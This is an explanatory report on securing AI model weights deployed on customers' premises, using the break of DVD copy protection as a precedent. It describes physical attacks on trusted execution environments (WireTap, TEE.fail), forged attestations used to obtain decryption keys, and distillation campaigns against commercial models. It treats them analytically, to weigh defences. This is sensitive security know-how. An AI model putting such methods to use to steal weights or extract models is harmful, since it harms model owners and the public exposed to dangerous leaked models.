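- The code in the TEE must be specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must establish that it does not leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload needs.

At SL5, RAND also recommends that the model owner employ experts to look for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights, including the TEE. For both levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner might keep the weights sealed from the start of training, so that even its own staff could not read them. Otherwise a thief could try to steal the unencrypted copy at the model owner's office instead of attacking the customer's TEE.

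RAND's condition about the key has a drawback when the hardware is in a customer's building. If the key service ran inside the bank's TEE, the bank would always have both the encrypted weights and the key on its premises, as the owner of a DVD player does. The model owner could also no longer refuse the key when the server restarted, unless it added some other check. An outside key service would let the owner refuse but would not meet RAND's condition.

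The condition about physical attacks is probably the hardest to meet on a customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list attacks by people with access to the machine among the inherent risks of TEEs, and note that a confidential computing design may treat some of these risks as out of scope. RAND's rule does not allow this for SL4 and SL5, and researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips.

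### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard for the policy and key-release steps. Siddique told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protected the customer from the model. This slightly understates NVIDIA's design, which aims to do both, but a common format would help model owners who do not want to write different rules for every customer.

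The manifest is a file that travels with the model. It identifies the weights and lists the approved software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The key service must have its own record of which manifests to accept, because otherwise a customer could write a more permissive manifest and sign it with the customer's own keys.

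The exchange follows the steps above, with a single-use challenge and a reply that only the attested program can decrypt. The standard also requires the program to renew its permission at set intervals after receiving the key. If it fails to renew, it must stop answering questions and erase the key.

If the interval were one day, a model owner could shut down a customer's server within a day of revoking its permission, whereas AACS LA needed about three months to revoke a leaked key. But the time limit works only if the program in the TEE enforces it. It can end the access of any customer who has not broken into the TEE, but it has no effect on one who has already copied the weights.

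OPAQUE published the standard as a developer preview, with software and 91 tests. The tests are divided into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. They cover the signatures on manifests, the conditions for releasing a key, the rules for a program that has received a key, and the records of which models derive from which others. The published software passes all 91 tests.

These results show that the software follows its own rules. The tests use synthetic certificates instead of real ones from chip makers, and they leave out the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification.

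The public demonstration is even more limited. The key service and the program requesting the key run as one ordinary process, without a TEE. The key is a placeholder, and the evidence the service checks is synthetic. When Siddique ran the demonstration with an approved hash, the service released the key. Siddique then changed the hash to simulate modified software, and the service withheld the key because the new hash was not on the approved list. The demonstration therefore shows how the policy works, but it doesn't test whether a customer could read the weights.

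OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the standard can work in practice, but it doesn't test the standard against a customer who has the server in its own building and is trying to open it. Siddique also warns that a key the software marks as erased may still be in a real machine's memory.

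### Two ways to put a model in the customer's building

AWS (2025) introduced AI Factories on 2 December 2025 to install its AI equipment in customers' data centres. Exactly a year later, the service added Claude, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Customers use the model through Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, as they do in Amazon's cloud. Wheatley reports that they can choose Opus, Sonnet or Haiku and, in some places, the more capable Fable.

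The evidence that OpenAI's models are also becoming available in AI Factories is weaker. Business Quarter and Boero (2026), in *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center*, both report that they are. OpenAI (2026) announced an expansion of its work with AWS on 1 December, but the products it described were for Bedrock in general.

The other approach is to run a private model on servers that the customer operates. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use its confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect "proprietary model weights and enterprise data" on customers' premises. NVIDIA doesn't name the model or describe how the key reaches the server. It also says that the voice AI company Deepgram and the security company Fortanix keep Deepgram's weights encrypted in a similar way in regulated organisations.

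NVIDIA's reference architecture is the best public guide to how such a deployment can work, although Dell and SpaceXAI may have done some things differently. In that design, the model provider controls the weights and the source code, while the customer controls which questions the model receives, where the answers go and what the system records.

The two approaches divide the work very differently:

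| | AWS AI Factory | Customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the building and power | The customer, in a data centre it owns or rents | The customer |
| Who supplies the machines | AWS | A manufacturer such as Dell |
| Who owns the machines | Probably AWS, which has not said so publicly | Normally the customer |
| Who operates them | Only AWS staff | The customer or its contractors |
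| Who can touch them | AWS staff, and potentially anyone the customer lets into the room | Anyone the customer lets into the room |

AWS does not say in its FAQ who owns the machines. AWS seems the more likely owner, because it uses the same equipment as in its own data centres and negotiates a price with each customer for the whole service. According to the FAQ, only AWS personnel may operate the machines, and a customer can require those staff to have a particular nationality or security clearance.

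An AI Factory also stays connected to an AWS region, one of the groups of data centres that make up AWS's cloud. Customers manage the system through that region, but the questions and answers stay on site unless they choose otherwise. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running the system without a network connection. Customers who want independence may see the connection as a weakness, but it is useful to the model owner because AWS can keep monitoring the machines and the owner should be able to cut off a customer. The makers of DVD players could do neither after selling a player.

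When the servers are the customer's own, no AWS technician is there to notice a missing machine or an instrument attached to a circuit board. The customer also administers everything outside the TEE, so the hardware alone has to protect the weights. NVIDIA has a version between these two, called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which the model owner operates dedicated machines on the customer's site and checks that they are genuine. In this version, the model owner does not have to trust the company that provides the infrastructure.

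No practical record exists yet of how well an AI Factory protects Claude's weights. AWS needs about three to six months to install one after the customer hands over a suitable data centre. A customer that handed one over on the day of the announcement would get its system in March 2027 at the earliest, though organisations that already have an AI Factory could start sooner.

### Nitro v7 and the protection of the weights

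Amazon's main security claim for AI Factories is that Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware AWS builds into its servers, provides "Zero Operator Access" for NVIDIA's GPUs and for Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. The AWS page on confidential computing describes Nitro as a combination of special cards, a security chip and a hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines.

The operator here is AWS, whose staff cannot log in to the machines or read their memory, so AWS cannot see the bank's questions or the answers. Amazon adds that the companies that supply the models have no access to the questions and answers either. These promises are about keeping the customer's data from AWS and the model suppliers, whereas protecting the weights means keeping them from the customer.

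Zero Operator Access helps with this indirectly. If AWS's technicians cannot read the memory, a customer gains little by bribing one of them or stealing one of their passwords. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of AWS's stated goals was to make AI data, including model weights, inaccessible to the infrastructure's operator. In an AI Factory, however, the customer controls who enters the building, as AWS does in its own data centres.

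Much less is public about the weights themselves. Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but these do not appear to be public. Neither company seems to have explained how the weights are encrypted on site, where the key service runs, or which of RAND's security levels the arrangement is meant to reach. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports Amazon's statement that Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic allowed Claude to run on customers' premises for the first time. This suggests that the new hardware helps protect the weights, though it is Amazon's account of Anthropic's decision.

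AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, had presented Nitro v7 the day before. His remarks, as extracted in Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, were mostly about speed, including a bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the previous version. The only remark on security in those extracts was that AWS continued to deliver "outstanding" results.

AWS has the components for the kind of key release described above. Its customers can use NitroTPM and Nitro Enclaves to produce attestations, and its key service can check them. Anthropic may well use these for Claude. If so, it would be relying on AWS both to run the machines and to guard the key, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as the convenient but less secure choice. This may not trouble Anthropic much, because AWS already runs Claude in its own cloud, and the new risk comes from having the machines in the customer's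 building.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. Cornelißen looked for an independent test of Zero Operator Access and found none. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a review of Nitro's security claims by the consultancy NCC Group, but it dates from 2023, long before Nitro v7. AWS (2026) points out, in slides for a conference on confidential computing, that its service terms limit its operators' access, which makes the promise legally binding. The same slides describe a mathematical proof that Nitro's isolation software lets no unauthorised information pass from one virtual machine to another. A model owner can rely on such a proof for protection from other programs on the same server, but not from somebody who opens the server's case.

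## 2025 and 2026: Physical attacks on the protected hardware

In September and October 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks that work for someone who can open a server's case. A deployer has that access every day, though an outside thief rarely does.

WireTap and Battering RAM affected SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs. *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) describes both as specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory, DDR4. Battering RAM exposed data in the TEE's memory. WireTap also exposed the attestation key, so an attestation no longer guaranteed that it came from a genuine TEE. The WireTap equipment cost less than $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

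On 28 October, four weeks after WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory. It exposed Intel attestation keys and data protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are TEEs for whole virtual machines. The equipment for this attack also costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. A news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. A bank that runs its own servers already has that control, though a bribed technician might find it difficult to get.

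Earlier research had put the price of comparable equipment at about $170,000. The drop in price matters less for AI models than for games, where Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost about $600. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training and fine-tuning a large language model costs tens of millions of dollars. A determined thief would therefore have paid the old price too, which leaves skill and access as the obstacles.

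TEE.fail also affects GPUs, because a GPU's TEE relies on the one in the main processor. The researchers showed that someone with a stolen processor key could run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass the GPU's attestation. Each GPU also has its own signing key. NVIDIA fuses this key into the chip at manufacture and never exposes it to software, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Nothing suggests that the researchers extracted a GPU's key, and they did not need one for their attack, just as the people who broke CSS did not need to open a hardware player.

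### A valid signature from a stolen key

A model owner cannot tell from a valid signature whether the attestation key is still inside the processor. The check uses only the signed text, the signature and the matching public key, so a signature made with a copied key also passes.

TEE.fail demonstrated this by signing an attestation whose description of the software was nonsense. The attestation passed Intel's standard check with the highest rating, "UpToDate". The check worked correctly, since the signature was valid.

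WireTap comes closer to showing how a deployer could steal a model. It used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that sends a secret seed only to machines whose attestations it accepts, and obtained the seed. A model owner's key service likewise releases a decryption key after checking an attestation. A deployer whose forged attestation passed that check could decrypt the weights file already on its disks without finding any flaw in the cipher. No such theft of a commercial model has come to light.

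A stolen attestation key is in some ways less dangerous than a leaked player key:

| | Leaked CSS player key | Stolen attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Who had it originally | Thousands of players | One processor |
| What it can do alone | Unlock the disc key on any disc | Sign false statements, but decrypt nothing |
| Whom the thief must deceive | Nobody | A key service, each time |
| What revocation prevents | Playing new discs | Any later key release that depends on it |

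Until somebody revokes the stolen key, its holder can sign any number of attestations, describing any software, on any computer. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes WireTap's researchers as saying that the key lets a hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". Even a machine with another company's processor can pass as Intel-protected, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

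The attestation key is not tied to one model or one model owner either. Suppose a company has encrypted models from five suppliers, and each supplier's key service accepts any up-to-date Intel processor. A thief with one stolen attestation key could then get the decryption keys for the models from all five. The stolen key would not reveal the keys of other processors, whereas Stevenson could derive every CSS player key from a single one. But the thief may need only one successful request per model, and the model owner cannot take back the weights by revoking the attestation key afterward.

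Even without a theft, an attestation does not show where a machine is or who can touch it. The Ritual developer points out that Google publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines. Anyone can run it on similar hardware in a basement, and the resulting attestation looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

The developer also thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, and that a government could order them to hand these over. The developer admits this is speculation. If it is right, a leak from a chip maker would resemble the collapse of CSS much more than the theft of one processor's key would, because it could expose many processors at once.

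### What Intel's position means for a model owner

The TEE.fail researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider. Intel said in a short notice that the research did not change its "out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". AMD also considers them out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. An update to the processor's internal software could not repair the memory protection, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

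This position is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre. The Ritual developer describes Google's as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, which keep most people away from the hardware. A customer renting a protected machine there worries mainly about hackers, other customers and prying administrators. An attack from inside would probably involve several employees, any of whom might reveal it.

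Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025, went further and called it a bad idea to use a TEE to avoid having to trust the host. Glaze sees the purpose of a TEE as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A cloud company that stole from its customers would also risk a business worth billions if one whistleblower came forward.

At a deployer's site, the guards work for the party that the model owner is worried about, so they will keep strangers out but let the deployer's own engineers in. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes such infrastructure as "untrusted from the model owners point of view". A TEE there has to withstand physical attacks by those engineers, the kind of attack that Intel excludes from its threat model.

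NVIDIA's promises are harder to reconcile with this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and excludes "sophisticated" ones. It counts devices attached to a server's DDR memory connections among the basic attacks. But NVIDIA leaves the encryption of that memory to Intel and AMD, which do not promise to withstand such attacks. TEE.fail became public about two months after NVIDIA updated the document.

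Schneier objected in November 2025 that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" ("secure enclave" is another name for a TEE). A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine and prove which code is running. Protecting a whole server from its owner would require anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, which banks and others use to store keys. Stubbs's description fits what Intel sells. But a model owner who does not trust the deployer needs the protection Schneier describes, which Intel does not claim to provide.

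The AWS AI Factory relies on a different system, Nitro. The Ritual developer says Nitro is not a TEE in the same sense as Intel's and AMD's designs, because it lacks their memory encryption, and that it would not help against an AWS insider with physical access. These comments may not apply to Nitro v7. AWS signs Nitro's attestations, which identifies the machine as AWS's, but in an AI Factory that no longer implies that AWS guards the room.

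### Whether NVIDIA encrypts GPU memory

An attacker who can obtain the key with a false attestation doesn't need to read the GPU's memory. But if the model runs in a genuine TEE, an attacker with physical access to the machine might try to read the decrypted weights from that memory.

NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its memory (Chrapek and colleagues; Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026). The GPU controls which programs may read the weights, but it stores them as plaintext.

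The papers contradict each other on whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts its GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100 added memory encryption, but they could not try it because no cloud company yet offered the chip in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Blackwell, like the H100, controls access to its memory without encrypting it. That same month, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, stated that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the B200 encrypts covers only data and commands moving to and from the GPU and traffic between GPUs. They measured speed and did not test the security.

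NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption for data that enters or leaves a GPU and, on Blackwell, for the links between GPUs. They make no clear claim about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips next to the processor in the same package. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But the document covers the H100 as well as Blackwell, so the sentence, read literally, would mean that the H100 also encrypts its memory.

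The best evidence is in release notes from the same month. NVIDIA (2025) states there that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The entry for the B200 is otherwise very similar but contains no such statement. NVIDIA would hardly have left out so valuable a feature if the B200 had it. A model owner should assume that it doesn't:

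| GPU | Memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200 | Probably not encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Traffic to external memory encrypted | One GPU per virtual machine in August 2025 |

The confusion is understandable, because *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study devoted to the subject, had to be pieced together from the company's fragmentary disclosures.

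Speed tests do not show whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably, while Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown in computation on the B200. That result is consistent with a GPU that doesn't encrypt its memory, but also with one that has dedicated encryption hardware. Blackwell has such hardware for the links between GPUs, according to a reply on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Jain and colleagues think that encrypting HBM would slow the GPU too much. The encryption would have to keep up with about 8 terabytes per second for each GPU in a recent Blackwell system and 22 for its successor, Rubin, according to figures from VentureBeat.

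None of the three attacks from 2025 read weights out of HBM. HBM is inside the GPU's package, which makes it harder to reach than a server's ordinary memory. Jain and colleagues warn that somebody with physical access could still recover the weights from it. The cost of such an attack is unknown, and NVIDIA would probably class it as sophisticated and therefore out of scope.

### Remedies up to December 2026

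Intel can already revoke an attestation key that it knows is stolen. TEE.fail built an automated program that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists, and told users to get a version from after 9 November 2025, which was twelve days after the announcement. Intel's response was much faster than AACS LA's, which took 87 days for the WinDVD keys, and it affects far fewer honest users.

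This works only if a key service downloads the new list. Intel warned that the checking tool supplied with the researchers' program used an old list and would keep accepting the fakes. Intel asks people to report any other keys they suspect have been stolen, but a key that a thief used only once might not raise suspicion.

A model owner could go further and reject every type of processor that TEE.fail affects. This would rule out most of the suitable servers that customers could buy, since Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and its Xeon 6 as affected.

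A less drastic option, also available now, is to stop relying on the signature alone. WireTap's researchers recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks already had such controls or added them. A model owner can likewise register each customer's servers and refuse all others. This would block a key stolen from any other processor, but not one stolen from a registered server.

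Intel has also specified Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it had not been released when the Ritual developer wrote, earlier in 2026. An alternative called Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm where a machine is, was already in use, but only at the most basic of its three planned levels. Either could help a model owner distinguish a guarded cloud data centre from somebody's garage. In a bank's own data centre, a statement signed by the bank would add little, because the bank is the party the model owner wants to check.

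Physical safeguards are available too, and cloud companies already use them. On a deployer's premises, they would help most if the model owner or another independent party controlled them, for example with its own locked cage, cameras and alarms. AWS does not seem to have disclosed whether it requires such safeguards for AI Factories.

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare-Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The model owner operates the machines, so the deployer does not automatically have the control over the operating system that TEE.fail requires. This is an improvement over servers that the customer administers, but the hardware is still in the deployer's building.

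*CloakLM* is a software measure that could be added to such a system. It scatters a model's weights around the GPU's memory, so that anyone who copied the memory would have trouble reassembling them. Jain and colleagues tested it on Llama and Qwen models and report almost no loss of speed. Their stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they assume that the attacker does not control the operating system. It would therefore be of little use on servers that an untrusted deployer administers.

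NVIDIA lists its new Rubin hardware as its third generation of confidential computing. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection across the rack. It also uses NVIDIA's own Vera processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, so the results from 2025 do not automatically apply to it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable physical test of the new system. NVIDIA says the system protects GPU memory, which could mean encryption or the access controls that the H100 already had.

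Hardware designed to keep its keys secret from its owner will take longer to develop. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort to build open hardware of this kind, is working on a chip that does not store its signing key. The chip would regenerate the key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The chip project alone is due to take four years, and a complete TEE built on such principles still needs a feasibility study.

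## Where the DVD precedent applies to model weights and where it does not

A DVD player and an AI server in a bank's building share a basic weakness because each must decrypt a secret while the adversary has the machine. They differ in most other ways, usually to the model owner's advantage. But a model may attract far more capable attackers than a film did, and its theft could do far more harm.

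| | DVD film | Model weights on a customer's site | Does the difference help the model owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and plaintext | In every player | In a TEE while the model runs | Somewhat, because a TEE is harder to open |
| Output | The film itself | Answers | Yes, apart from distillation |
| Exposure | Millions of anonymous owners | A few known customers | Yes, while there are few sites |
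| Control after delivery | None over discs already sold | The owner can withhold the key | Yes, if the site is online |
| Size | Up to 8.5 gigabytes | About a terabyte | Only against remote thieves |
| Harm from a leak | Lost sales | Lost sales and possibly danger to the public | No |
| Useful life | Decades | Often much shorter | Yes, for commercial value |
| Likely attackers | Hobbyists and pirates | Companies and states, with AI to help them | No |

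### The key in the machine

Schneier argued that a machine cannot show a film without having both the key and the decrypted film. A server that runs a model must likewise have both the key and the decrypted weights, even if the model's owner sends the key only after checking the server. Schneier also expected that somebody would eventually get past any tamperproof hardware, and the attacks on the Xbox One and on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs) support this.

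The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to ensure that reading the contents of a trusted execution environment (TEE) is "not an economically or logically viable attack", and doesn't claim that it is impossible. That is compatible with Schneier's position, since he was asking whether an attack is possible, not whether it is worth the attacker's effort.

In money terms, an attack is worthwhile if

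p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the weights are worth to the thief, and C is the cost of trying, including the risk of getting caught. Suppose a model is worth $50 million to a thief who has a 10% chance of getting it. The thief could spend up to $5 million on the attempt and still expect to come out ahead. Microsoft only had to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than about $600 worth of games. Hardware that costs $1 million to break would be more than enough for a console but too weak for this model.

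For a bank, C is very large, because a bank caught stealing a model could face lawsuits and lose its customers' trust. An intelligence service has much less to fear. The Consortium acknowledges that some academic institutions may also weigh the consequences differently. Academics may spend months breaking a system to publish the result, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

The Consortium also limits which attacks a TEE should withstand. The Consortium includes basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the connection between processor and memory or plugging a device into a port. It generally excludes attacks that need long-term or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping away a chip's layers or probing it with an electron microscope. But a deployer has long-term access from the day the server arrives. Intel commits to less than the Consortium does, because it treats TEE.fail, an attack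 that monitored the connection to memory, as out of scope.

Schneier's argument applies to model weights, so a deployer with enough time, money and skill will probably get them. The Consortium's aim is still worth pursuing, because most deployers would not spend millions of dollars and risk their business to steal a model.

### Why a model's answers are not its weights

A DVD player has to send the decrypted film to a screen, which is why Schneier thought that secure hardware would have to include the display. A model's weights can stay inside the TEE while the model runs, so the customer can read every answer without seeing them. The early DVD copying programs, which captured the pictures from a computer's video card, therefore have no direct equivalent for weights. This is probably the most important technical difference between the two cases, because sealed hardware can protect a model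 without making it useless.

The partial exception is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The copier sends the original model many questions, records the answers, and adjusts the weights of its own model until that model answers similarly. AI companies also use distillation legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

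Other companies distill models without permission. In September 2026, three US government agencies warned of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies write that this significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs.

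Some details in the warning are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The general finding is better supported, because Anthropic had already reported that three of the same companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Distillation can involve far less data than stealing the weights. A token is about four characters of English text, so a billion tokens take up around 4 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. A distiller collects the model's answers as examples of what it can do and uses them to train different weights, rather than reconstructing the original ones.

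A copy made by training another model on the original's answers is usually incomplete. It tends to improve most on the kinds of task the copier asked about, and the copier still needs a model of its own and the computers to train it. A thief who took the weights would have all of the original model's abilities immediately.

A customer can distil a model without opening the server it runs on, and can do so just as well over the internet. Distillation is therefore a poor argument for keeping a model out of customers' buildings, although moving the model there could make distillation harder to detect. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for suspicious prompts and usage patterns, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had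 reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent.

Such defences work best when the model owner can see how people use the model. In an AWS AI Factory, according to Amazon, the model owner cannot see the questions or the answers. Automatic checks inside the system could replace some of this monitoring, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said publicly whether Claude's on-site version has them. This secrecy makes the product attractive to a bank, but it could also help a dishonest customer distil the model. The model owner would at least know which customer had the system and could limit how many questions the customer's hardware can answer.

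### How many people have a machine to attack

By 2000 more than five million American households owned a DVD player, and the studios could not choose who bought one. A hacker could buy a player anonymously in a shop. A model owner, by contrast, can choose its customers, knows where every server is, and has a contract with each deployer. So far Amazon has named only three organisations interested in running Claude on site.

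Even a small risk per site adds up as a model owner adds customers. If each of n sites has the same chance p of leaking the weights, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an assumed 1% chance per site, this gives

20 sites: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

400 sites: 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

These figures only illustrate how a risk that looks acceptable for one customer can become a near certainty across many customers. Nobody has enough experience with such deployments to estimate the true risk at a site, which also depends on how long the weights stay there.

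So many people owned DVD players that a break was almost inevitable. Even if each household had only a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a key and publishing it, the chance of at least one leak among five million households would have been 99.3%.

Real sites are not independent either. Many will use the same processors and loader, so a single flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case, where either every site leaks or none does, the chance of a leak is 1% for 400 sites, the same as for one. The formula treats sites as independent, so it can overstate the chance of a leak. But the 1% can also rise suddenly at every site with the affected hardware when researchers publish a new attack.

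Customers also differ in how trustworthy they are. Suppose 19 customers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights and one has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 12%, but it would be about 2% without the risky customer. A model owner can refuse to sell to that customer, while the film studios could not stop somebody from buying a player. This advantage depends on the model owner being willing to lose sales.

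A contract does not bind a burglar who reaches the machine, and a bribed technician may ignore it. But the number of buildings where the hardware is exposed need not grow as fast as the number of users. Amazon says that a customer can share an AI Factory with a community it trusts, such as the agencies in a national government programme.

The strongest argument for applying the DVD precedent to model weights is that one leak is enough to defeat the protection. Once one customer's copy of the weights is on the internet, it makes no difference to the model owner that 399 other customers kept their promises. Keeping the weights at fewer sites makes a leak less likely, but it does not limit the damage if one occurs.

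### Control after delivery

The film studios had no technical control over a disc they had already sold. A model owner that relied only on a contract would be in much the same position because, as Pogorelec points out, the contract's terms have no technical force once the weights leave the owner's data centre. Online key release gives the owner some technical control, because the owner can refuse later requests for the decryption key. A deployer with a stolen attestation key may still be able to get the decryption key.

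A site without a network connection loses much of this benefit. Armed forces, for example, may insist on keeping a system off all outside networks. The server then needs a local source for its keys, so the model owner cannot refuse a request for them. The owner also cannot see unusual behaviour as it happens, and new revocation lists arrive only when somebody brings them.

As a compromise, the model owner could deliver permissions by courier, each valid for 30 days. The owner could stop delivering them, but might have to wait up to 30 days for the last one to expire. The TEE would also need a clock that the deployer could not turn back. This is still better than CSS, although a disconnected server, like a DVD player, must keep working for long periods without checking for permission.

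One proposal is to build a lock into the model itself, so that it would stay locked even outside the TEE. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets a small group of especially influential weights to zero and uses their positions and original values as the key. Films have no good equivalent, because a viewer can still enjoy most of a film with a few scenes missing, while a model may become useless without a small fraction of its weights.

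Wang and colleagues tested their lock on image classifiers and on small language models such as BERT. In one test of sorting pictures into 100 categories, accuracy without the key fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. The lock still worked after updates to the model because the method lets updates change only the weights that form the key.

That may help if a locked copy leaks, even to a thief who knows the model's architecture and tries to retrain it with limited data. But the researchers assume that the thief has not broken the TEE. The server must put the missing weights back to run the model, so a deployer who could read the TEE's memory would find all the weights there. The lock therefore gives little protection against such a deployer, who is the most important attacker to guard against on a customer's premises.

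### Whether the size of a model protects it

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. A dual-layer DVD holds 8.5 gigabytes, so the weights would fill about 118 of them.

The size is an obstacle for a thief who has broken into the server over a network. At 100 megabits per second, copying the weights would take

10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

compared with about 11 minutes for the DVD. The site can slow this down much further, because answers in text need very little bandwidth. If the site limited the server's outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days, and somebody would have more time to notice it. The thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, at some cost in quality, but half a terabyte would still take 46 days.

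A deployer who owns the site doesn't have to use that connection. After extracting the weights, they could copy them to a portable drive in less than 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, and nobody at the site would raise an alarm about the traffic.

The deployer may not need to copy the weights out of the TEE, because the encrypted weights are already on the site's disks and an AES key is only 16 to 32 bytes long. If the deployer obtains the key with a false attestation, the model's size offers no protection. Nor does it stop an outside thief who copied the encrypted file earlier, perhaps over many months, and then obtains the key.

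File size gave the studios some protection in 2000, when sending a compressed film by modem took about 26 hours, but faster connections soon removed it. A model owner can still slow remote thieves by limiting the server's bandwidth, but should not rely on that limit to stop the deployer.

### What a leak would cost, and to whom

The studios feared lost sales, but the DVD business prospered despite the break of CSS. A company whose model weights are stolen could also lose sales and might survive just as well. The precedent does not apply if the model can help people make weapons or break into computer networks, because the harm then falls on people who have never dealt with the model's owner. Anthropic names biology and cybersecurity as areas where distilled models could do significant harm, because companies have released such models without safeguards as robust as those of the original models.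 Stolen weights could be worse, because the thief would have the whole original model and could try to remove its safeguards by retraining it.

If anyone publishes a dangerous model's weights, no court order or update can bring them back. DVD CCA couldn't recall DeCSS either, but its release was mostly harmless to the public. A chance of a leak that would be reasonable for a film could therefore be far too high for a dangerous model.

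The attackers would also be different for model weights. The people who broke CSS were programmers working in their spare time, and the one who packaged the result was fifteen. A state trying to steal weights can buy several copies of the same server, practise on them for years, and recruit somebody at the deployer's site.

The programmers of 1999 published what they had found, but an intelligence service that stole a model's weights would probably keep them to itself. The model would then spread less widely, but its owner might never learn of the theft. Everyone could see when hackers had broken CSS and AACS, whereas several years without a leaked model could mean either that the protection had worked or that the thieves had kept quiet.

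Model owners have one advantage over film studios, which is that they replace their products much sooner. People still buy and watch films from decades ago, so the break of CSS exposed a back catalogue of lasting value. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that attention moves quickly to the newest model, although the rest of the traffic did not move.

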